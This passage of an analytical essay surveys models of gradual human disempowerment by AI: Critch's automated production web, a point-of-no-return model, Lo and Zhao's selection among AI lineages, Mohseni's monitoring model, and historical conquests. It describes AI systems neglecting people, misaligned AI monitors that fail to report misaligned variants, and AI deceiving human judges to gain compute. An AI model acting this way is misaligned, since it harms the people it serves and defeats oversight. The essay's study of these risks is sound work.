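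He expects all this to follow a long, comfortable period. Goods and services would become very cheap, and people might live in luxury while the machine economy doubled many times. The danger would come when land or energy became scarce again. An acre that housed 10 or 100 people might then support millions of digital minds, which others might consider more deserving. Leaving the acre to its human owners could look selfish, or even criminal.

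This account explains why somebody might want to take the last of people's land, since they would profit from it and have a moral excuse. It still depends on what those in charge come to believe, and Duvenaud admits that he can't decisively rule out people collecting a small rent forever. He puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but this is not an estimate of extinction, because by doom he means the destruction of almost everything he values, which could happen while people were still alive.

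### Industries that serve machines

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how industry could make Earth unlivable even if no one wants people's land for a better cause. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, software first helps managers run companies and then replaces the managers. Fully automated companies make deals and products faster, so other companies have to automate too. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they form what Critch calls a production web, a group of companies that can keep going without any input from people.

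For years the AI-run firms supply people with cheap goods, and courts find no harm to consumers that would justify breaking them up. But the firms' goals, which come from training for productive business, do not include keeping people alive. Once they no longer need to please anyone, they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

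Critch tells three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. By then, a government could shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them. All three versions end the same way because competition drives them, so making any single company or AI system safe would not prevent that ending.

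*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a version in which robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they earn more than crops, and pollution that doesn't affect machines rises. Most of the remaining people die within a few years after the world gives up agriculture. The paper covers the death of "all or almost all" people, which is a looser standard than extinction.

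Its timetable also looks too fast. It has robots overtaking people at nearly all work soon after 2030, but most humanoids in factories were still on trial in 2026. By the earlier rough figures, solar farms for data centres would need about 40 years of very fast growth to cover as much land as crops do. Factories and robots would need land too, so that much land could be taken up sooner.

In the 2024 essay *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, Critch gives a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50 per cent chance that they die out through this slower industrial process. This implies about a 77 per cent chance (50/65) that the slow process kills everyone if the early disaster is avoided. Critch assigns most of the 50 per cent to scenarios in which control is handed over between 2030 and 2040 and the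 last people die between 2040 and 2050. These are personal forecasts that are not based on a model.

People would have to let this happen, and Critch expects 1 to 10 per cent of them to do so willingly, out of what Critch calls successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. Obedient AI wouldn't solve the problem because it would obey these people too. But these people would have to prevail over everyone else, including rich and powerful people who want to live.

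Critch's remedy is to protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Their owners would then have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. This seems sensible while people still have political power, but they would need to keep that power to maintain the protection.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the share of power below which people can no longer reverse their disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that definition, people could pass the point of no return while they still had elections, property and plenty to eat, if their decisions could no longer change humanity's direction.

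This point could lie far above the share people need to survive. Survival takes only a fixed amount of necessities, but to reverse the decline, people have to outvote, outbid or outfight whoever benefits from it, and that depends on their relative strength.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Let s be the human share of income this year, and let people's political influence be

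p(s) = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

This is the earlier formula for success in a conflict, with a decisiveness of 2. Suppose people lose a twentieth of their share each year because AI businesses grow faster than theirs. Through taxes and laws they win back up to a fifth of the AI systems' share, in proportion to their influence. Next year's share is then

s − 0.05 × s + 0.2 × p(s) × (1 − s).

| Human share this year | Political influence | Lost to AI businesses (points) | Won back through politics (points) | Net change (points) |
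|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 4.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 | +2.5 |
| 30% | 15.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | +0.7 |
| 21% | 6.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 15% | 3.0% | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

People's share settles at about 79 per cent if it starts above 21 per cent, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. The 21 per cent point of no return is about four times the share needed for subsistence, which is roughly 5 per cent of today's output.

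The decline would be easy to miss at first. People's share would take about 75 years to fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If total output meanwhile grew by 3 per cent a year, their income would more than double. Their share would never fall by more than 5 per cent of itself in a year, so if output grew by more than about 5.3 per cent a year, their income would keep rising indefinitely. They would go hungry only if growth slowed or if necessities became more expensive as the economy grew.

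The point of no return also depends on the model's assumptions. If people could win back at most 12 per cent of the AI systems' share each year, the point would be 35 per cent. If they could win back less than 10 per cent, their share would fall towards zero even from 100 per cent. Nobody has measured the real rates, so we can't use the model to work out where the real point lies or whether there is one.

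### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that speeds up the decline, so people do very little as they watch their position get worse. Jedlička expects them to organise and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did when they destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the people who lose work to AI will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Others will depend on AI companies for their living and defend them, so Jedlička considers open conflict between the two groups plausible.

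Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Fear of very powerful AI might change its development before anyone builds it, which he calls a social singularity.

There is stronger historical evidence that people resist than that their resistance works. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Workers later won more, but employers and armies still needed them at the time. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

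In the illustrative model, resistance would remove the point of no return if it grew stronger as people lost power. But if organising it took money and leverage, it would weaken just when people needed it most. Successful resistance could also be dangerous, because it might start a war while both sides were still strong enough to fight one.

Differences between countries might matter more for extinction. A single country that kept its people safe would be enough to prevent it, as long as the country could defend itself and industries elsewhere didn't ruin shared air and water. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least power.

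### A few people with all the power

Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the process would more likely concentrate power among a few people than take it from everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, companies can easily make more AI systems, and competition among the systems would push wages down. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent.

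The essay accepts that most people could lose their influence, but argues that there is little reason for the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies to lose theirs if their AI is aligned. They are few enough to make agreements, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of a disaster. The essay's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

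If this is right, humanity's total share of power could stay near 1 while a few hundred people held nearly all of it. Those people would presumably want to stay alive, so extinction would be much less likely than if AI systems held it. Everyone else might have no more protection than under AI systems, so the risk of mass death could still be high.

According to the essay, the danger is more serious if AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. With about 20 leading AI companies competing, people might start to prefer flattering systems to truthful ones and accept AI spending a growing share of the economy on its own aims. But the essay argues that this probably wouldn't last. People would have millions of AI systems work on alignment for several years, and those systems would probably either make good progress or turn out to be badly misaligned. A slow decline would also give people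 time to notice the problem and respond, but they would have to do so before the point of no return.

### Faster disasters

A faster disaster may interrupt this slow process. AI that can replace engineers, soldiers and officials could also help someone design a plague, win a war or carry out a takeover. Any of these could kill people decades before they ran short of land. Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is that gradual disempowerment gets partway, and then alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

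This makes humanity less likely to starve at the end of a long decline, but it doesn't make the early decline safe. Each power grid, army or ministry that people hand over to AI would make a later takeover easier and leave fewer people able to stop it. The risk of extinction could rise as people gave up control of weapons and infrastructure, even while they still owned most of the world's wealth.

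## Selection among AI systems and the size of the human population

In Critch's story, firms that serve people lose out to firms that don't. Similar competition could act on AI systems. Developers copy and modify the systems that do well and retire the rest, and the systems compete for limited compute. If systems that devote fewer resources to people spread faster, the AI population could come to neglect people even if no system changed its goals. This would be natural selection, which requires only that members of a population differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates.

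Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, models humans and machines as separate populations, each with its own growth function, that compete for inputs in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, add selection among AI systems, which in their model can drive the human population towards zero.

### AI lineages that fail together

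Lo and Zhao count AI in instances, each a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, so a human generation contains roughly 25 to 120 AI generations.

In each cycle, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more instances (self-directed) or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as public health work (aligned). The aligned share, f, is the fraction of instances that are aligned. Alignment here means helpful behaviour, whatever the system's goals.

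With probability p, a cycle brings a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared software or a failure of the power supply. An instance then leaves h_A successors through its own ability to recover, and h_H more if people restore it. People try to restore only aligned instances. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures their accuracy. If m is the number of successors a self-directed instance can pay for in an ordinary cycle, the average numbers are:

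| | Ordinary cycle | Cycle with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − c) | h_A + s × h_H |
| Self-directed instance | m | h_A + (1 − s) × h_H |

A lineage of AI systems that helps people grows more slowly in ordinary cycles but gets more help from them after a shock. Because growth compounds, one disastrous cycle can undo many good ones. If AI cannot recover alone and people never make mistakes, a lineage that acts only for itself dies out at the first shock, while one that also helps people survives. Selection can therefore favour some helpful behaviour as insurance against shocks.

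Helping people gives a lineage of AI systems an advantage over its rivals only if people direct their support to the systems that help them. Otherwise, if aligned systems make people richer and more numerous, people can support more AI, but lineages that contributed nothing gain as much as those that helped.

### Two thresholds for any alignment

When people offer only restoration after shocks, the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is

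f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

where r = 2s − 1. A result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and helping is cheap. The second subtracts for restoration that people give to self-directed systems by mistake. The third subtracts for AI's ability to restore itself.

Setting f* to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours some alignment only if people's accuracy is above

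s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p],

or equivalently, only if AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity to restore it, is below

h_max = rp / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

Lo and Zhao use an example in which shocks occur in 2 per cent of cycles and helping costs 10 per cent of earnings. The formula then gives these aligned shares:

| People's accuracy | AI cannot restore itself | AI restores itself a tenth as well as people do | AI restores itself a fifth as well |
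|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even an AI population that cannot recover at all without people has no incentive to help them if their accuracy is below about 86 per cent. With perfect accuracy, the incentive disappears once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, which could happen long before AI is self-sufficient.

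A lineage could also spend its earnings on its own repair capacity. When a unit spent this way produces more recovery than a unit spent on helping people, selection favours dropping alignment entirely. This change is abrupt, unlike the gradual decline across each row of the table.

These results assume that copies of a system choose their behaviour independently, which lets a lineage hedge by mixing aligned and unaligned behaviour. But copies of one model may well act alike. Lo and Zhao show that if all copies behave the same way in each cycle, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, with perfect accuracy, their formula gives full alignment only if AI restores itself less than about 0.6 per cent as well as people do.

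### Why some alignment can be too little

A second equation describes human population growth. Let ν be the number of AI instances divided by the number of people. Growth per human generation is

γ + Λ(ν) × [f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋].

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ is people's exposure to AI, which is zero when there is no AI and rises with ν, the number of units of compute per person. Since ν does not depend on who owns the compute, it could rise a millionfold while people kept legal title to every data centre.

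As exposure approaches its maximum, Λ_max, growth stays positive only if the aligned share is above

f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max) / (β₊ + β₋).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human population would grow by 10 per cent a generation without AI, that β₊ and β₋ are both 20 per cent, and that Λ_max is 1. Then f_req is 25 per cent. If selection favours an aligned share of 20 per cent, the population grows by 4 per cent a generation at half the maximum exposure but shrinks by 2 per cent at full exposure, because the harm from the other 80 per cent of AI activity exceeds natural growth and the aligned share's benefits combined. With an aligned share of 30 per cent, the population would grow by 2 per cent a generation at full exposure.

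Lo and Zhao prove that both populations grow without limit if f* is above f_req, and that the human population declines towards zero if f* is below it. The proof assumes that AI can outgrow humanity with no human help. The value f_req is a true extinction threshold, since a population of whole people that keeps approaching zero must eventually reach it. But it is a threshold in how AI systems behave, and the theorem doesn't determine how long the decline takes. A population of 8.2 billion shrinking by 2 per cent a generation would take about 1,100 generations, or some 30,000 years, to fall to one person.

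### Dilution and free riding

Even if selection favours enough alignment at first, two processes can remove it. One is dilution. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of restoration after each shock, each AI instance gets less of it as the AI population grows, so the ratio h_A/h_H rises even though AI has become no better at restoring itself. In the example with perfect accuracy, if AI starts out a tenth as good at restoring itself as people are, all incentive to help is gone once the AI population has slightly more than doubled.

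Under Lo and Zhao's Corollary 5, the human population then declines towards zero with probability one. This result assumes that AI can outgrow people unaided, that people give no rewards in ordinary cycles, that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever grows fastest, and that a fully self-directed AI population would do enough harm to reverse human growth. It also assumes a fixed supply of restoration, which doesn't suit every kind of repair. A software patch, for example, can restore a million copies as easily as one, and elsewhere in the paper Lo and Zhao assume that restoration works this way.

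The other process is free riding among people. Checking which AI systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits from the good behaviour it encourages. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who restore systems at random, and assume that people inherit these habits. If both groups benefit equally, the group that checks grows slightly more slowly and gradually disappears. Accuracy falls, then alignment falls, and under the same assumptions about growth and harm, the human population declines towards zero (Corollary 6). If those who check keep part of the benefit for themselves, the habit can survive, but only if enough people have it to begin with.

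Taken literally, this process is very slow. Suppose that 90 per cent of people check with perfect accuracy and that checking lowers their growth by 1 percentage point a generation. In the earlier example, selection favours some alignment until the proportion who check falls to about 71 per cent, which would take about 130 generations, or 3,500 years. Free riding among companies or governments could be much faster, since a company can stop paying for safety tests within a year. But a government can fund those tests from taxes, and the model includes no such institutions.

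### A simulated race

In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao let the size of the human population affect how well people can restore AI. Shocks hit one AI generation in ten, helping costs a fifth of earnings, and people's accuracy is 98 per cent. AI's own restoration capacity is 0.5, and people's capacity equals the human population, N, in the model's units. The aligned share that selection favours is then about

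f* = 0.48 − 0.47/N.

| Human population (model units) | Aligned share favoured by selection | Enough for survival (above 32%)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | No |
| 1.5 | 17% | No |
| 2 | 25% | No |
| 3 | 32.5% | Yes |
| 10 | 43% | Yes |

Selection favours some alignment once N is above about 0.97, but people need N to be above about 2.9 to survive in the long run. Between those levels, they are in a race against the growth of AI. While there is little AI, the human population can still grow, which makes human support more valuable and raises the share of AI systems that are aligned. But the AI population is growing too, and its self-directed members do increasing harm.

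Lo and Zhao show two runs with the same starting point but different random shocks. In one, five shocks during the first human generation held the AI population back. The aligned share passed 32 per cent in generation 4, and the human population then grew without limit. In the other, the first generation had only one shock, so the AI population grew faster. Human growth turned negative before the aligned share was high enough, and as the human population shrank, people's support became even less valuable. The aligned share fell to zero and the human population declined towards zero. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing.

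The result is different if AI cannot restore itself. As the human population shrinks, people restore less, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. With less AI, people suffer less harm and their numbers can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population does not converge to zero, provided exposure to AI has an upper limit. In a run with 80 per cent accuracy, the aligned share stayed at 20 per cent, below the required 32 per cent. The human population fell, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

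This supports the view that being needed protects people from extinction, even when AI behaves too badly for the human population to keep growing. The protection is limited, because the theorem rules out a steady decline to zero but not repeated crashes. The model treats population as a continuous quantity that can recover from any level above zero, whereas a real population that crashed to a handful of people might not recover.

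### Variants that keep more for themselves

Mohseni, whose bargaining model treats AI as a single party, also considers an AI population made up of competing variants. An aligned variant leaves people a share x of resources, a misaligned one leaves them nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

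σ × q < x.

Suppose that aligned variants leave people 10 per cent, and that a variant which keeps everything doubles every year. An aligned variant then doubles about every 13 months. Without sanctions, misaligned variants would grow from 1 per cent of the AI population to half of it in about 66 years and to 99 per cent in about 133 years. The share left to people would fall from 9.9 per cent to 5 and then to 0.1. If monitors caught half of the misaligned variants and took half of what those had, the expected loss would be 25 per cent. That is more than the 10 per cent aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants would die out. They would still spread if monitors caught only 15 per cent, because the expected loss would then be 7.5 per cent.

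Monitors that are themselves AI systems create a tipping point, because misaligned monitors don't report misaligned variants. With the 25 per cent expected loss, misaligned variants still die out if they start below 60 per cent of the population, but take over if they start above. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

The expected sanction limits how much aligned variants can give people without losing ground, so a small human share is easier to protect than a large one. The share people need to subsist could be as low as 0.05 per cent in an economy 100 times larger, and an expected loss only slightly above that would protect variants that left people just enough to live on. Enforcement that had become too weak to preserve a generous share might therefore still keep people alive.

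Some very caring AI systems would not solve the problem, because each system would prefer that another one support people. Mohseni shows that a system gives only if every system that cares more has already given everything it has. The most caring systems therefore stop growing while the others expand. If even one system with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that restores pre-AI welfare, but the proof doesn't show that it falls to zero.

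Mohseni also simulates a transition in which AI becomes a thousand times more capable while also becoming more independent and gaining bargaining power. If the mix of AI variants stays fixed, average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level when capability reaches about 180 times its starting value. That threshold drops to about 110 times with slow selection, 30 times with medium selection and 7 times with fast selection. In every case, four fifths of the AI population starts with an alignment of 0.99 or higher, so a well-aligned start gives little protection against fast selection.

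### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, doubt that natural selection will make AI selfish. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, compares today's AI to domesticated animals, because developers and customers decide which systems get copied and mostly choose obedient and helpful ones. Their choices guide the process even though their tastes differ and nobody plans it centrally, just as the choices of thousands of farmers and dog owners guided the breeding of crops and dogs.

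In a paper Boudry discusses, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels object that developers select AI for intelligence, which affects how easy it is to control. They say farmers, by contrast, select animals for traits like milk or fur, which have no such effect. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This example is weak, because a chess program can only play chess.

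Boudry expects some AI systems to eventually escape human control and reproduce by themselves, but doubts that this would cause extinction, partly because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite usually needs its host, so the comparison best fits Lo and Zhao's case of full dependence and gives little reassurance about AI that could live without people. Boudry also argues that people would have well-behaved AI to help them fight back, which applies whether or not the escaped systems need people.

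Selection need not favour the best replicators even when AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which people decide how much compute each system's descendants receive. A system's successor may be nothing like it, so the population's average success at reproducing can fall indefinitely. The average reaches the highest attainable level if reproductive success has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of faithful copies. But if deceiving human judges helps a system get more compute, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests allocating compute by objective tests to reduce this risk.

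### Assumed harm and missing rewards

Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI reduces human population growth, but they don't model how. Competition for land and energy, which Korinek describes, is one possible mechanism. In Lo and Zhao's equation, the last survivors also face the most harm, because the number of AI instances per person rises as people disappear. In reality, a few thousand people in a remote valley might be less exposed than a city of millions, which matters a great deal because extinction requires everyone to die.

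Nobody has measured the quantities in the model. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and note that there is no record of the kind of shock they describe. They assumed that AI could not restore itself and tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values. The aligned share was high enough for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. With more favourable ranges for four of the quantities, the figure was 99.7 per cent. The result depends heavily on the ranges chosen, and neither figure is a probability of survival.

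The model also mostly assumes that AI behaviour adjusts immediately. When Lo and Zhao simulated gradual adjustment in three cases, it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. Developers might change their systems, or people might change their policies, many times before selection was complete.

The most important omission from the extinction results may be that customers already pay for AI that is useful to them, even when nothing has broken down. Lo and Zhao's general model allows for such rewards, and adding one worth 20 per cent of an instance's ordinary earnings raised the 2.4 per cent figure to 36.4 per cent. If the extra reward that aligned systems can expect covers the full cost of helping, selection favours full alignment no matter how well AI can restore itself.

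People need income to pay these rewards, so their share of income matters here in a way it doesn't in the rest of the model. Suppose again that helping costs an AI system a tenth of its earnings, and that people can identify helpful systems perfectly. To make full alignment worthwhile for AI systems once AI no longer needed restoring, people would have to give them a tenth of what they earned. If people had less than about 9 per cent of all income, they could not afford this even if they spent nothing on themselves. If helping cost only 1 per cent of earnings, they would need about 1 per cent of all income. Below the threshold in either case, people could no longer buy full alignment, but extinction would follow only if the remaining self-directed systems did enough harm.

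## Peoples and species that lost most of their power

Many peoples have lost most of their power to others through conquest, though humanity has not yet lost that much to AI. On AXRP, Assadi argues that such conquests rarely ended in genocide or in the weaker side losing everything it owned. He discusses the Aboriginal Tasmanians, the Cherokee, the Aztec nobility and the princes of British India. These cases differ in the size of the power gap, whether the conquerors had a use for the conquered, whether both sides lived under the same laws, and how many of the conquered survived.

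### Aboriginal Tasmanians

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. European sealers reached its offshore islands in the 1790s, and Britain founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803. Records show that at least 311 Aboriginal Tasmanians were alive in January 1831. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) works backwards from these survivors to estimate a population of between about 3,800 and 12,100 in 1795, depending on how much disease the models assume. By these estimates, only 3 to 8 per cent remained by 1830.

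The model with the least disease gives these figures:

| Year | Resources people could still reach | Population (1795 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 98% | 98 |
| 1810 | 95% | 93 |
| 1815 | 80% | 84 |
| 1820 | 70% | 72 |
| 1825 | 65% | 57 |
| 1830 | 20% | 8 |

The population collapsed when people lost most of the resources they still had, which looks like a threshold. But Byard and Maxwell-Stewart estimated those losses from sheep numbers and rough guesses about access to the coast, then used them to calculate the population. Disease also struck in the same years. In this model, infertility from sexually transmitted infections would by itself have reduced the population to 70 per cent of its original size by 1830, and outbreaks of lung disease after 1827 would have reduced it to 43 per cent. Lost land, hunger and violence account for the rest of the fall. Settlers reported meeting much smaller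 groups after 1827, which gives some independent support for the timing.

The colonists wanted the land but had little need for Aboriginal labour, because Britain sent at least 73,500 convicts to Tasmania over 50 years. The best sheep pasture was grassland that Aboriginal people had kept open by burning. The government declared martial law in 1828 and sent more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts to sweep the settled districts in 1830, although Assadi describes the fighting as a series of decentralised clashes. Historians' estimates of the number of Aboriginal people killed include 800 and 878, compared with about 200 colonists killed.

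Most survivors then surrendered, and the government moved them to a mission on Flinders Island. They were no longer a threat there, and the authorities gave them food and medical care. Yet between 1832 and 1841 the mission recorded 161 deaths and only seven births of children who lived to their first birthday. Its population shrank by an average of 17 per cent a year, fast enough to halve in less than four years. An AI with only slight concern for people may likewise fail to provide what they need to survive, even if it doesn't want them to die.

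Assadi is wrong to call the Tasmanians "pretty much extinct", and Tasmanian Aboriginal people reject the claim. They did not die out with Truganini in 1876 or Fanny Cochrane Smith in 1905, as TheCollector's *Who Was the Last Aboriginal Tasmanian?* explains. Estimates of the number of people of Tasmanian Aboriginal descent in 2016 range from 6,000 to over 23,000, depending on who counts. Many descend from women who lived with sealers on the islands, outside the mission. At least 25 such women were alive in 1831. Their families survived partly because the women and the sealers could have children together, which people and AI cannot do.

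### The Cherokee

By the 1820s the Cherokee, whose land lay in Georgia and neighbouring states, had a written constitution, a newspaper and farms much like their neighbours'. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native peoples to take up intensive farming and give up most of their land, while Andrew Jackson simply took it. Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan was working and that Jackson's policy was irrational because it would lead peoples further west to stop trusting the United States.

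In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native land titles within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. Jefferson also wrote that if the country ever had to fight a tribe, it would not stop until that tribe was "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi". Distrust did not prevent later expansion. The United States made well over a hundred more treaties with Native nations before it stopped making them in 1871, and it took most of their remaining land.

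The Cherokee also used American law. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did not enforce it. A small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty in 1835 against the elected government's wishes. In 1838 the army began forcing about 16,000 people to move west, and the usual estimate is that 4,000 died. The demographer Russell Thornton estimated in 1984 that about 10,000 more Cherokee would have been alive by 1840 without removal, including children who were never born.

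The Cherokee lost most of their land again around 1900, when Congress broke up their shared holdings and largely dismantled their government. Their share of power had twice fallen to almost nothing by American standards. Many died when the army drove them from their homes, but the population later grew while their share of power was still tiny, and the Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens.

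### Nobles and princes

Assadi is right that part of the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel received the right to tribute and labour from the town of Tacuba, and Mexico paid pensions to Moctezuma's descendants until the 1930s. The Spanish needed local rulers whom people would obey, but they did not want a rival king, and Hernán Cortés hanged the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, in 1525. The historian Charles Gibson describes in *The Aztecs Under Spanish Rule* (1964) how most native lords lost wealth and authority as Spanish officials took over their work.

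Ordinary people fared far worse than the nobles. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 range from about 5 million to 25 million, and only about a million remained a century later. Epidemics caused most of the deaths, and forced labour and hunger raised the toll. If historians had only the noble families' records, they would greatly underestimate the catastrophe.

Indian princes kept more of their power. Under British rule they governed about two fifths of the land and nearly a quarter of the people. A few thousand British officials could not have run the whole country. The historian Barbara Ramusack describes in *The Indian Princes and Their States* (2004) how the princes served as cheap and useful allies. Assadi mentions the rulers of Hyderabad, who lost their state in 1948 to independent India rather than to Britain. The last ruler kept much of his private fortune.

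The princes' history also supports Assadi's argument that attacking one owner frightens the others. Between 1848 and 1856, Britain annexed several states, often by refusing to recognise an adopted heir. The annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857, after which Queen Victoria promised to respect the remaining princes' rights. But fear of expropriation mattered because Indian soldiers could fight, and the same fear among powerless owners might not have changed British policy.

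| People | Gap in power | What the conquerors wanted | Shared institutions | Who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Very large | Land | Almost none | About 3–8% by 1830 |
| Cherokee | Large | Land | Treaties and courts, without enforcement | About three quarters of those removed |
| Aztec nobility | Smaller at first, since Cortés relied on Indigenous allies | Tribute, labour and local rulers | Spanish law and titles | Many noble families, but a small minority of the wider population |
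| Princes of British India | Large | Taxes, troops and allies | Treaties and titles | Nearly all ruling families |

The groups that conquerors found useful did best, which fits the argument that being needed protects people. But these groups also shared institutions with their conquerors, and the Tasmanians, who did worst, faced the largest gap in power. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. The Cherokee case suggests that shared institutions are not enough to protect a weaker group when the stronger side wants land and won't enforce its own law.

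Groups that vanished are harder to study than groups that survived. The Beothuk of Newfoundland lost access to the coast as settlers moved in, and the last known Beothuk died in 1829. Historians know little about them, and don't know how many smaller peoples disappeared without record. A list of well-documented conquests therefore probably makes survival look more common than it was.

Human conquerors, like the people they conquered, needed air, water, crops and a mild climate, so they had no reason to make the land unlivable. An AI economy might not share those needs. In that respect, even the Tasmanian case may be too hopeful a guide to what AI would do.

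### Rummel's claim that power kills

The political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to measure how killing varies with power. He coined the word "democide" for a government's intentional killing of unarmed people, and argued that governments kill more when nothing restrains them. This bears on R(s) because people have less power when their rulers have more power over them.

*Statistics of Democide* (Rummel, 1997) compares 214 national regimes, including all 141 it found to have committed democide. It scores each regime on how much the government controls society, from liberal democracy to totalitarian rule. The correlation between this score and killing within the country is 0.50, so differences in power account for about a quarter of the variation in killing. Killing also rises faster near the totalitarian end of the scale. This resembles a risk curve that gets steeper as people lose the last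 of their power.

The sample makes the pattern hard to interpret. Rummel chose the other 73 regimes himself from the 291 that he thought had committed no democide, aiming for variety and preferring countries that had gone through a large change in power. Regimes that committed democide make up two thirds of the sample but only a third of all the regimes he identified. He also acknowledges that this analysis does not yet account for war, rebellion or ethnic division. Killing of foreigners was largely unrelated to the power score, so a government that answers to its own citizens may still kill people who, like Aboriginal Tasmanians under the British Parliament, have no vote.

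The death counts are weak too. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, finds that Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia rely largely on hearsay and biased authors, and are much too high compared with demographic research. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but Dulić argues that they don't necessarily, especially where the high and low figures are far apart. In *A Reply to Rummel* (2004), Dulić adds that Rummel's response avoided the main criticism, which was about his sources.

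Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, likewise thinks Rummel almost always chose figures near the highest guesses, though she respects the scale of his work. She calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause" of mass violence. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, but its executions numbered only in the hundreds when she wrote. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its forces killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989 and 1990 while suppressing a rebellion.

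Even if Rummel's curve were right, it would measure killing, not extinction. For Cambodia, one of the worst cases, Harff has used death tolls ranging from 1.2 million to 3 million out of about 7 million people, and the Khmer Rouge still needed the survivors to grow food.

### When a group's claims make it a target

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models what rulers gain from killing. In the model, a government receives money from taxes and natural resources and has to share some of it with a minority. The amount depends on the minority's size. Killing members of the minority reduces tax revenue, but it also reduces how much the rulers have to share.

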